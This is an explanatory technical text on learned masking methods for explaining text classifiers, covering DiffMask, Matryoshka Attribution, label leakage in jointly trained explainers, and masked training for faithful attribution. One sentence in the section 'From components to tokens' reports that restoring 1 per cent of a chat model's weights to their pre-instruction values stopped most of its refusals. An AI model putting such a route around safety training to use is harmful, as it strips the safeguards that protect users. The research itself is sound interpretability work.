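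After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use sigmoid(log α) in place of s. With the same limits and temperature, a gate then closes fully once log α falls to −2.40, even though a gate with that value was still open in 31 per cent of training draws.

| Method | What the classifier reads during training | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Hard masks | Correct on average, noisy |
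| Straight-through | Hard masks | Biased, less noisy |
| Concrete | Fractional masks, never exactly 0 | Correct on average for the fractional masks |
| Hard Concrete | Masks with values of 0, 1 and between | Correct on average for those masks |

### DiffMask

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues brought Hard Concrete gates to the explanation of transformer classifiers in 2020. Their method is DiffMask, short for Differentiable Masking, which *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* introduced. DiffMask predicts its gates from the vectors inside the frozen classifier:

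1. Run the classifier on the full text and keep every token's vector at every layer, starting with the embeddings.
2. At each layer, a small network with one hidden layer sets the location of a Hard Concrete gate for each token. The gate's value is that layer's vote.
3. Multiply a token's votes from the embedding layer up to some chosen layer. A single vote of zero hides the token.
4. Blend each embedding with a learned baseline vector according to the product.
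5. Run the classifier on the blended text and compare its output with the original one.

Training adjusts the small networks and the baseline over many texts. De Cao and colleagues also changed the stretch limits to −0.2 and 1.0, because only an exact 0 guarantees that no information leaks and an exact 1 has no special importance. They start training with the gates almost certainly open, which they call fundamental for good convergence.

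The objective is a version of the smallest-set problem from earlier. DiffMask minimises the expected number of non-zero gates, provided that the divergence D between the original and new outputs stays within a limit m. Gradient descent can't handle such a condition directly, so a Lagrange multiplier λ turns it into a price:

expected number of non-zero gates + λ(D − m)

Training adjusts the gates and the baseline to lower this sum, and adjusts λ to raise it. If m is 0.5 and D is 0.8, plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.03 to λ, which increases the penalty for changing the output. Once D falls below 0.5, λ shrinks and the gates can close further. The user sets m, the tolerated change in the output, which is easier to interpret than the weight of a size penalty.

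The tolerance can still be large. De Cao and colleagues used a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. For the invented review that a two-class model rates 0.94 positive, a divergence of 0.5 would let the probability fall to about 0.48, enough to change the label. The multiplier also only pushes the divergence towards the limit, so some texts may still exceed it.

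### A test against exact search

De Cao and colleagues tested how well the gates solve the search problem by comparing them with exhaustive search on film-review sentences of up to 25 words, which make up 54 per cent of the dataset. The classifier was a small one-layer recurrent network, not BERT. They fitted separate gates to each sentence instead of predicting them from hidden layers, so the test measures only the optimisation.

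| | REINFORCE | Hard Concrete gates |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an optimal set | 8.83% | 32.67% |
| Precision of the kept words | 74.69% | 81.26% |
| Recall of the kept words | 80.82% | 85.89% |
| F1 | 73.57% | 80.75% |

REINFORCE used a moving average as its reference loss, so the test did not compare against its most basic form. The Hard Concrete gates found an optimal set nearly four times as often as REINFORCE did, while keeping a similar share of words. But they still missed it in two out of three sentences, even though the texts were short and the classifier was simple. The high F1 score suggests that most misses were close. The test doesn't show how the gap grows for a 250-word review, where nobody can compute the optimal set.

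De Cao and colleagues don't regard the optimal set as a good explanation, because of hindsight bias. In their question-answering example, gates fitted to one text gave much the same result as exact search, keeping little besides the answer. The full method, with gates predicted from hidden layers and trained on many texts, also kept the question and the competing names. It can prune a token only if a small network can predict from the token's vectors that the token is dispensable.

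### What DiffMask found in BERT

When DiffMask hid 46.3 per cent of the input tokens of a 12-layer BERT sentiment classifier, the classifier's F1 score rose from 37.9 to 38.3 per cent. Masking 67.6 per cent of the vectors inside the network gave an F1 score of 38.9 per cent. But F1 compares predictions with the correct labels, so it could stay level even if many individual predictions changed. Agreement with the original predictions would be stronger evidence of faithfulness.

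Throughout the validation set, the gates closed on determiners, punctuation and pronouns and stayed open through more layers for adjectives and nouns. They also stayed open through more layers for strongly positive and negative words than for neutral ones. The separator matters inside the network but not as an input. In the upper layers, BERT could do without the vectors of nearly all ordinary words, which led De Cao and colleagues to suggest that it uses the separator to collect information from the sentence.

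For question answering they studied a 24-layer BERT. One passage mentions where two football teams practised and stayed, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. "Santa Clara Marriott", the Broncos' hotel, became dispensable only around layers 13 to 16. More generally:

- On average, the gates dropped conjunctions at the embedding layer and prepositions at the first layer. Proper nouns usually lasted beyond layer 14.
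- Punctuation, which the sentiment model could do without, usually lasted beyond layer 17. It marks sentence boundaries, which help to locate an answer.
- Words in the question stayed visible through more layers than words in the passage.
- When BERT gave a wrong answer, the words of the right one still stayed visible about 60 per cent of the time.

De Cao and colleagues describe these results as what the model "knows" at each layer. More cautiously, the results show that a small network can predict from the vectors at layer 16 that the hotel is unnecessary. BERT itself may not use that information at layer 16, or at all. The same objection applies to any method that trains a probe on hidden layers, and keeping the probe simple only partly addresses it.

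### One ranking for every size

DiffMask's limit m selects one trade-off between size and fidelity. A different trade-off needs another training run, and the two resulting sets need not fit inside each other. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, which appeared in September, train one score per component for all sizes at once. They call the method MAttr. It has no size penalty. Each training step draws a random budget k and computes

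αᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that the α values add up to k

Here sᵢ is the score of component i and αᵢ its mask value. A few dozen rounds of bisection find c. With four components, the mask looks like this:

| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

As the budget grows, every component becomes more visible, but their ranking stays the same. Smaller sets therefore fit inside larger ones like Russian dolls, hence the name. After training, a set of any size consists of that many top-ranked components.

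Unlike Hard Concrete gates, this mask never reaches 0 during training. It approaches a hard mask only as the scores spread apart. Arora and colleagues tested whether hard masks would train better on 12 combinations of task and language model. They kept the top-ranked components, replaced the others with their values on a contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

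| Mask during training | Gradient | Whole components | Connections between components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft top-k | Its own | 2.06 | 6.59 |
| Hard top-k | That of the soft top-k | 1.96 | 6.88 |
| Hard top-k | Identity straight-through | 1.70 | 6.73 |

Hard masks did slightly worse on components and slightly better on connections. But the identity version, which also used a simpler optimiser, fell to 0.25 on two of the 12 component tasks, which is no better than chance and an example of a straight-through gradient producing a useless result.

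### One training step and integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues also proved that this training starts out as ordinary gradient attribution. Write gᵢ for component i's input-times-gradient effect on the loss: the slope of the loss multiplied by the difference between the component's own value and its replacement. The slope for its score is then

αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) × (gᵢ − average g)

where the average gives each component the weight α(1 − α). The subtraction, or centring, comes from the fixed budget, since raising one mask value has to lower others. The effects belong to the partly masked run rather than to the original input. All scores start at 0, so the first mask has the same value everywhere, and the first step is centred input-times-gradient multiplied by a constant.

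Applied to words, four invented effects with a budget of 2 would give:

| Word | Effect g on the loss | Minus the average of −0.2 | Score after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "funny" | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.10 |
| "moving" | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.05 |
| "start" | 0 | +0.2 | −0.05 |
| "slow" | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.10 |

"Start" has no effect, but it gets a negative score because it helps less than the average word. The scores always add up to zero, so they rank the words but don't measure each word's share of the credit.

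The second proof averages that first step over the random budgets. If t is the visible share of every component, a uniform choice of budgets moves t evenly between 0 and 1, which is the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input. The expected score after one step of size η is

−(η/6) × (IGᵢ − average IG)

apart from an error that shrinks as the number of components grows. This version of integrated gradients weights each point on the path by 6t(1 − t). The midpoint counts 1.5 times as much as in the standard method, and a point at t = 0.01 counts only 0.06 times as much. Other budget distributions change the weights, and one of them recovers the standard method exactly.

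The optimiser also matters, because the proof assumes plain gradient descent. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, plus a small constant. If that constant is tiny, Adam's first step depends only on the gradient's sign, so "funny" and "moving" receive equal scores. Arora and colleagues found that the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ hurt results when they ranked individual neurons, and that 10⁻² fixed this.

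The methods differ after the first step because later gradients depend on what the mask has already dimmed. How much this helps depends on the test. On whole components, MAttr scored 2.06 and integrated gradients 1.30 on the measure above, which uses the same preference that MAttr trains on. On a stricter measure, which counts only whether the right answer stays ahead and gives small sets more weight, MAttr scored 0.48 and integrated gradients 0.47.

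### From components to tokens

The main experiments in *Matryoshka Attribution* mask attention heads, neurons, connections and weights. They do not rank input tokens, and in the component tests the whole input counts as a single unit. In one experiment on weights, returning 1 per cent of a chat model's weights to their values before instruction training stopped most of its refusals.

The experiment closest to token attribution used one photograph of a dog and a cat. MAttr ranked the 196 image patches that a vision transformer reads in about 30 seconds on one graphics card. It scored higher than the other methods on keeping the dog's label ahead of the cat's, and 2 per cent of the patches were enough to make the dog's breed the top class. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that MAttr had been trained on the same objective and image.

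The same algebra applies to text. For internal components, the path is straight only in the mask values, because each component's own value shifts as earlier ones change. Input embeddings have nothing before them, so their path is a straight line from the baseline to the text. The soft top-k also works on input tokens in practice. *VisionSelector* (2025) uses the same sigmoid and threshold to choose which image tokens a multimodal model should keep, although its aim is to save computation.

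MAttr would also need other changes to score tokens. It learns one score per component from hundreds or thousands of prompts, which works because a head in layer 9 is the same head in every prompt, while the ninth word differs from one review to the next. Each text would need either its own training run, with the risk of overfitting described earlier, or an explainer network that predicts the scores, which Arora and colleagues suggest as future work.

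Tokens also lack a natural replacement like the value from a contrasting prompt. A zero baseline would fit badly with the path weights, 6t(1 − t), because in many transformers the output of the first normalisation barely changes until the mask is very close to zero, where those weights are also close to zero. A soft top-k that reaches exact zeros would remove the leakage. Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023) developed such operators in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* and used them to prune networks, among other tasks.

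Using a single ranking also assumes that the best set of each size contains the best smaller sets. Suppose "fine" is the best single word for a review, but "not" and "bad" are the best pair. A ranking that puts "fine" first would include it in every pair, so it can't produce both sets. When Arora and colleagues trained separate masks for different sizes, 90 to 97 per cent of the components in a smaller set were also in the larger ones, so requiring nested sets would have changed little there. The overlap may be lower for words that only work in combination.

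### Choosing the size

A weighted size penalty usually requires several trial runs. Arora and colleagues trained a mask with Hard Concrete gates on model components and found that pushing harder towards small sets improved results for those sets but worsened the average over all sizes. Training a separate mask for each size helped, but it took about 50 times as much computation as MAttr and still scored lower on average.

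With a random budget, we still have to choose how often each size comes up. For a text of 250 tokens, uniform budgets would select five tokens or fewer in only 2 per cent of steps, while budgets drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale would do so in about a third. In tests on neurons, the logarithmic schedule raised the score that favours small sets from 0.56 to 0.62, averaged over eight tasks, but lowered the score over all sizes from 6.2 to 3.9. The logarithmic schedule is probably better for highlighting five words in a review.

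### Redundant words and random seeds

All these methods still adjust the mask in small steps, so they can get stuck. The earlier classifier outputs 1 only if "not" and "good" are both visible. If their gates open independently with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the average output is π₁π₂, and its slope with respect to π₁ is π₂. When both gates are open 5 per cent of the time, the slope is only 0.05, and a modest penalty on mask size will close them permanently. When both are open 95 per cent of the time, the slope is 0.95. This is a good reason to start with open gates, as DiffMask and MaRC do.

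Starting with the gates open doesn't determine which word the mask keeps when either "superb" or "excellent" is enough on its own. Suppose each visible word adds a penalty of 0.1. If both gates start with a 95 per cent probability of being open, both probabilities fall to 90 per cent, where the slopes are zero but the balance is unstable. If chance puts "superb" at 91 per cent and "excellent" at 89, the next steps raise the first and lower the second until one gate is always open and the other always closed. Another random seed can produce the opposite result. Both runs find a smallest sufficient set, but their heat maps mark different words as important.

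Across five seeds, DiffMask's input attributions for BERT had an average standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small. But the average would also be low if two words in a 20-word input swapped attributions between seeds and the other 18 never changed. Reporting the standard deviation for each word would show which words changed.

MAttr's average quality score was also stable over three seeds, at 2.03 with a standard deviation of 0.04. On one set of science questions, however, the standard deviation was 0.43, and the seed used for the main results scored 2.99, above the three-seed mean of 2.50. Even a stable score would not prove that the rankings agree, since exchanging "superb" for "excellent" in a ranking leaves the score unchanged.

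## Can a learned mask give away the answer?

An explainer reads the whole text before it chooses which tokens to keep, so the choice itself can carry information about the class. Suppose we train an explainer together with a predictor, a classifier that sees only the masked text, and reward the pair for correct labels and small masks. The explainer can classify each review itself, then keep the first token if the review is positive and the second if it is negative. The predictor only has to learn which position corresponds to which label. For "slow start, but funny and moving", the explainer would keep "slow", and the predictor would correctly predict "positive" even though that word suggests the opposite.

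A learned mask can give away the answer through label leakage, where the mask conveys something about the label that the kept tokens do not. The explainer can also encode the label in its choice of tokens. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* gives the example of an explainer that keeps a full stop if the prediction is positive and a comma if it is negative.

A mask that keeps one token of a 250-token text can encode up to 250 classes through the position of that token. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under joint training with a size penalty keeps at most one feature. Joint training therefore favours masks that encode the label whenever the real evidence for the label spans several words.

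### A digit classifier that needs one pixel

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X, a method that trains its explainer and predictor together, classified 96.0 per cent of the images correctly using one pixel from each. A model given every pixel classified 97.8 per cent correctly.

EVAL-X is a separate classifier meant to expose the code. It was trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden and never saw the explainer's masks during training, so it could not learn what they stand for. The table compares each method's own predictor with EVAL-X on the same masked images.

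| Method | How its predictor learns | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | With the explainer | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | With the explainer | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | With the explainer | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | On random masks | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, EVAL-X does little better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X is the most informative comparison for REAL-X because it uses the same kind of gradients and penalty but trains the predictor jointly. Joint training seems to be the main cause of the 30-point gap between them, although BASE-X also ended up with a heavier size penalty.

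EVAL-X may do badly on small masks simply because its training images show about 392 pixels each, and almost none show only a few. This hardly matters for L2X, because the value of a single pixel could not distinguish ten digits with 96 per cent accuracy, but it makes the middling scores of INVASE and BASE-X harder to interpret.

### Features that decide which others count

A mask can also leave out a feature that the predictor needs. Suppose a support ticket's urgency depends on the amount of money if the ticket is about a refund, and on the error code if it is about a login. An explainer can keep only the amount for refund tickets and only the error code for login tickets. The predictor can then infer the type of ticket from which one is visible, so the explanation never includes "refund" or "login", even though they determine which other information matters.

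Jethani and colleagues tested this on inputs of eleven random numbers, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others affect the label. A correct explanation always includes the eleventh number. Across three such datasets, L2X included it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent, and REAL-X in all cases.

### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced as a remedy, separates the two kinds of learning:

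1. Hide each feature with a probability of one half and train the predictor to give the correct label from the rest.
2. Let the explainer choose a mask for the same input, and run the predictor on the result.
3. Use the predictor's loss and a size penalty to update the explainer, but not the predictor.

The predictor learns how visible features generally relate to the label, without learning to infer the label from this explainer's choice of features. However, it must handle a huge number of possible masks. In the tests with eleven numbers, 3 to 11 per cent of the features that REAL-X kept were irrelevant, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for INVASE.

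Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard. They prove that a method is free of leakage only if the probability of choosing a set of features depends solely on the values in that set. They also test several methods on a problem with ten binary features, where the best accuracy possible without leakage can be calculated, and find that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceed that accuracy.

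REAL-X could do this without any learned code, as a small example shows. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. With both features hidden, a predictor trained on random masks outputs the average label, which is 1. The explainer can therefore hide both features when the sum is 1 and show both otherwise. Every prediction is then correct, although the explainer shows only half of the features on average. Anyone who knows the explainer's rule can tell from an empty mask that the sum is 1.

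Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, provably avoids leakage. It reveals features in steps, bases each choice only on the values it has already revealed, and never hides a feature once it is revealed. It has to make its first choice before seeing any values, so with text it would start by revealing the same position in every review. That makes little sense, because the fifth word of one review is unrelated to the fifth word of another.

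The strict standard also seems too demanding for explanations of an existing classifier. An explainer that keeps "funny" because it is the strongest word in a review would fail the standard, since its choice implies that no hidden word was stronger. But the explanation could still be faithful to what the classifier used.

### Random replacements in Hide&Seek

Joint training can produce a code because a fixed baseline, such as zero, marks a feature as hidden. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but removes this marker. It uses the earlier blending formula but draws each feature's baseline at random from that feature's values in the data, which makes it hard for the predictor to distinguish real values from replacements. It also raises the size penalty gradually, so the predictor can learn the task before the masks shrink.

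Ellinson and colleagues also prove a more general result, which covers any feature that matters only through the range it falls into, such as above or below zero, even if the other relevant features are the same in both cases. If the two ranges are equally common, a jointly trained pair can hide the feature half the time without losing accuracy, because hiding it can signal that it falls in one of the ranges.

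The results of the tests with eleven numbers were close to this prediction. INVASE identified the deciding feature about 51 per cent of the time and L2X about 58 per cent, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median of 100 per cent. Training and generating explanations took 5 seconds in total for Hide&Seek, 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible with hard masks if the replacements follow the correct distribution given the kept features. But they treat the set of kept features as fixed, whereas the explainer selects it based on the input. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the explainer keeps every 1 but replaces every 0 with a random 0 or 1. The predictor then receives a 0 only when the original value was 0, so a 0 reveals the value that the explainer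 masked.

In practice, the method uses soft masks and draws each replacement independently, which the guarantee does not cover. Tests still showed little sign of leakage, even with strongly correlated features. However, none of them used text, where independent replacements would be easy to spot. For example, replacing "start" with a random word might turn "slow start, but funny and moving" into "slow bicycle, but funny and moving".

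### Two objections from rationale extraction

Rationale extraction for text usually means training an explainer to select words and a predictor to classify the text from those words. The standard criterion, maximum mutual information, is to select the words that are most informative about the label. In practice, this means minimising the predictor's classification loss.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that this criterion can create false evidence even in clean data. In a hand-picked example, a system correctly labelled a beer's appearance as positive after selecting only a full stop. For this to work, it is enough that the explainer selects full stops more often in positive reviews, even if they are no more common there.

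Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review, chosen without regard to the label. Its training accuracy was about 95 per cent, whereas a predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58 per cent on the same fragments. They conclude that the first predictor had learned from meaningless patterns. That seems right, but the result is better evidence of memorisation than of a code, since the fragments were not chosen to signal the label and the predictor generalised poorly to new reviews. The full-text predictor may also have scored poorly because it was not trained on fragments.

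Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) object in *Breaking Free from MMI* that the criterion barely rewards completing an explanation. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive label. Once the explainer has selected one half, adding the other barely lowers the loss, so the gradient towards the full explanation is small. The same problem arises with "funny" and "moving".

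Their alternative selects words that give the encoder's final representation a large norm, on the theory that networks respond more strongly to features they have learned to use. Its selections matched human annotations better than the standard criterion's. But a strong response does not show that a word affected this particular label, so the closer match is not yet evidence that the selections are more faithful to the model.

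### What freezing the classifier prevents

Attributive Masking Learning and the DNA explainer both train against a frozen classifier. Since its weights never change, the classifier cannot learn that a visible first token means "positive". But it already responds to many inputs in unintended ways, and an explainer can learn to exploit those responses. The mask then acts as an adversarial input, optimised to produce a chosen output.

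*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that a single token can be enough to give away the label. The researchers trained four copies of EVAL-X on film reviews and used their votes to choose one token from each review that would indicate the desired label. A fifth copy, which had no part in the choice, then scored 84.0 per cent accuracy from that token alone. A long review usually contains words that favour each label, so a search can nearly always find one that supports the desired label.

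| Setting | Can the classifier learn a code? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer and predictor trained together | Yes | The kept tokens may have nothing to do with the label |
| Explainer trained against a frozen classifier | No | The explainer may learn tricks that work on many texts |
| Mask fitted to one text | No | The mask may exploit a quirk of that text |

A mask fitted to one text cannot use a convention that spans many texts, but hundreds of gradient steps can still fit it to a quirk of the classifier. Soft masks increase this risk because they allow blended inputs that no real text would produce. MaRC's noise and its bias toward phrases make such solutions harder to find but don't rule them out.

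*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) similarly distinguishes two problems. A mask trained jointly with the classifier can encode the prediction, and a classifier trained on natural data can produce artefacts when it receives masked input. Freezing the classifier solves only the first problem.

### Masks built for a chosen class

Even a mask that keeps only genuine evidence can mislead by hiding the evidence against a class. Many methods are prone to this because they explain one class at a time. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". A model might predict a 55 per cent chance of readmission from the full note, but 80 per cent if the explanation leaves out "denies".

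They prove this can happen even when the explanation is for the model's predicted class. Their example has two independent features: x₁ is 1 with probability 0.8, and x₂ is 1 with probability 0.5. Class 1 is certain if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Otherwise it has a probability of 0.5, and two other classes have 0.25 each, so class 1 is always the top prediction. The explanation keeps x₁ if it is 1, and otherwise keeps x₂.

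| x₁ | x₂ | Share of inputs | Class 1, given both features | Kept feature | Class 1, given the kept feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.50 | x₁ = 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1.00 | x₁ = 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.50 | x₂ = 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.50 | x₂ = 0 | 0.90 |

If only x₁ = 1 is visible, x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability of class 1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If only x₂ = 0 is visible, that probability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The explanation therefore overstates the probability of class 1 in the first and last rows, which cover half of all inputs. In the first row, it hides the feature that makes the prediction uncertain.

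These probabilities are exact, so the overstatement doesn't come from a classifier's errors on masked inputs. But the selection rule is hand-made, and the proof shows only that overstatement is possible, not how often it occurs in practice.

Explaining the true label is riskier because the explanation then depends on the answer. *Don't be fooled* tested this on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. With many methods, the correct label was more likely given only the top features than given the whole input. The DNA study's accuracy would have the same problem if its researchers applied the mask for each test sequence's true class to that sequence.

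One remedy is to preserve the probabilities of all classes instead of maximising the probability of one. The kept-text loss in Attributive Masking Learning does this, whereas MaRC's loss rewards a mask for raising a prediction from 0.52 to 0.99. The usual sufficiency score, on which a negative value is better than zero, also rewards such an increase.

The practical benefit for text is unclear. On the discharge summaries, with explanations for the predicted class, LIME had an average log-likelihood of −0.614 (higher is better), compared with −0.618 for SHAP-KL, a version of SHAP that compares all class probabilities. The confidence intervals overlap. Methods that compare all class probabilities did better on the other two datasets, though only narrowly on the heart recordings.

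### Checks a user can run

A **random-target test** trains a mask to produce a class chosen at random for each text. If the masks reach random classes as easily as the predicted class, and with as few tokens, their success reveals little about the original prediction. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* uses a related test, in which a second explainer looks for words that make the predictor choose a wrong class. The second explainer succeeded very often against predictors trained with the standard joint method. Its success rate fell to about 50 per cent after Liu and colleagues trained the predictor to give both classes equal probability on the words it selected. The change also improved agreement with human annotations by up to 9 points. A single success doesn't prove a fault, since a mixed review contains real evidence for both classes.

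One test is to run a **held-out classifier**, which had no part in training the explainer, on the masked texts. If the explainer and the original classifier were trained jointly, a large fall in accuracy is a strong sign that the masks encode the answer, provided that the held-out classifier can handle masked text. It should be trained on random masks, because a classifier trained on the explainer's masks could learn the code too. If the original classifier was frozen, a fall is weaker evidence, because two good classifiers can rely on different words.

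Passing this test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* selected the ten words in each film review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. EVAL-X scored 83.7 per cent on those words, although the selection used nothing about the original classifier except its prediction.

**Masks for wrong classes.** One check is to apply the masks for several classes to the same text and compare the results. If the "negative" mask also makes the classifier predict "positive", the masks don't separate the evidence for the two classes. *Don't be fooled* advises users to view the explanations for every class, but acknowledges that this may be an unrealistic burden. With 1,878 genera, a user could reasonably check only the few most probable ones.

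Keeping the mask but filling the visible positions with words from another text directly tests whether those positions encode the label. If the predictor still gives the original label, it is probably relying on the mask rather than the words.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that they knew which features a model had to use. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and extracted rationales, and recommended testing new attribution methods this way before deployment. The artificial marker suggested earlier for the DNA classifier would be such a test, and a rare word could be planted in film reviews for the same purpose.

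## Is a classifier's response to masked input good evidence?

Occlusion, LIME, Shapley sampling and trained masks all treat a change in the classifier's output on masked text as a sign of what the hidden part contributed. But a classifier trained on whole texts has not learned how to respond to texts with gaps. If the probability of "positive" falls when "funny" is masked, the cause may be the missing evidence, the unfamiliar gap, or both.

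Hard masks can leave so little text that the input no longer resembles the classifier's training data. Keeping 5 per cent of a 250-token review leaves 13 tokens among 237 [MASK] tokens. BERT's pretraining masks a much smaller share of tokens, and ordinary training on reviews masks none, so that later training may even erase what the model learned about [MASK]. Soft masks have the same problem, and it may be worse, because gradient descent chooses their blended embeddings for their effect on the output and can settle on ones that the classifier handles badly.

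### A confident answer to an empty text

A softmax classifier assigns a probability to every class, even when the input contains no information. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words. Masking a one-word text always produces the same input, a lone [MASK]. The training data never contained that input, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights.

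Suppose two copies of this classifier, trained with different random seeds, agree on every word in the dictionary but respond differently to [MASK]. The probabilities are invented.

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for [MASK] | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion score of "superb", which both rate 0.97 positive | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Occlusion score of "dull", which both rate 0.95 negative | 0.85 | 0.15 |

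According to these scores, the first copy barely relies on "superb" and the second barely relies on "dull", even though the two copies behave identically on every real word.

Trained classifiers respond badly to fully masked texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested RoBERTa classifiers with every token masked, which leaves little information besides the length of the text. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse than one that always answers with the most common class, a baseline that a sensible classifier should at least match.

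Such a bias does less harm within a single text if it is constant. If masking any one word shifted the log-odds by the same amount, every log-odds occlusion score would be wrong by that amount, but the ranking of the words would still be right. A bias that varies with a word's position or neighbours would change the ranking.

### Why the random seed matters

The usual form of the objection, which Hase and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues (2019), is that nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues think this form is too weak. For a single trained classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. A classifier trained on masked inputs would be a different classifier.

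Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data about which words count as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, the data give little guidance, so the random seed and training settings such as regularisation strength have more influence on the classifier's outputs. An explanation built from those outputs partly describes accidents of training, which readers mistake for learned evidence. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. The same argument applies to sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which also come from masked inputs.

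This is a good reason to expect the seed to have some influence, but it doesn't show how much. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that seeds affect neural networks even on familiar inputs, but leave the effect on explanations to future work. They trained ten classifiers per dataset, each with a different seed, so comparing the top-ranked words across the ten would directly test that effect.

### Training on masked texts

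Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on masked inputs so that they are familiar. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens and has the same label. They use random masks because calculating real explanations during training could take a thousand times as many model runs. In some limited trials, real explanations also caused problems because they kept changing as the weights changed.

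A classifier trained on masked texts with their original labels should output the probability of each label given the visible tokens. An individual label may look wrong when the mask hides the decisive word, as when "not good" becomes "good" but keeps the label "negative". But the best output depends on all the training texts that look the same after masking. If 70 per cent of those that show only "good" are positive, the best output for "good" alone is a 0.70 probability of "positive".

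On SNLI, this training improved BERT's accuracy on randomly masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement also mattered much less once the classifier had trained with it. [MASK], blocked attention, deletion and zero vectors gave nearly the same accuracy, although zero vectors were still 2.23 points worse than blocked attention when 80 per cent of the tokens were hidden.

The table shows the drop in accuracy on whole texts and the change in comprehensiveness, both in percentage points. Parallel local search chose the tokens to remove. The SST-2 explanations cover only very short sentences.

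| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 | 56.31 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 | 37.72 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 | 39.95 | 26.96 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 | 56.28 | 49.25 |

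Accuracy falls by about 0.7 points on average, which many users would accept. Comprehensiveness falls much further on most datasets. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the fact that when masked texts are unfamiliar, a search can more easily find one that pushes the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. If they are right, much of the 72.78 points on BoolQ came from the unfamiliarity of the masked texts, and it would be a mistake to prefer the ordinary classifier because it seems easier to explain.

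However, masked training may change what the classifier relies on. A classifier that often sees reviews with "superb" hidden may learn to use "excellent" instead, and removing any one set of words would then actually matter less. The two classifiers have different weights, so comparing them can't separate this effect from the effect of familiarity with masked input. Masked training also doesn't make every method look worse. Integrated gradients' sufficiency scores improved on all five main datasets, for example from 20.78 to 9.05 on BoolQ.

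### Faithfulness measurable models

Madsen and colleagues build on this remedy to make what they call a faithfulness measurable model, a classifier whose training allows people to test explanations of it by masking. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Leave half of each fine-tuning batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and mask tokens at random at that rate.
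2. Use a statistical test to check whether masked texts look familiar to the classifier.
3. Mask the tokens that an attribution ranks highest, and compare the loss of performance with the loss from masking random tokens.

Hase and colleagues trained on four fixed rates, whereas this method covers the whole range. Averaged over 16 datasets, it did not lower performance on unmasked texts. Half of each batch was kept unmasked, because masking every training text lowered performance and often made training unstable. Training takes longer, with roughly twice as many passes through the data. Training the larger RoBERTa model was also sometimes unstable on two synthetic question-answering datasets, in three of five runs at worst.

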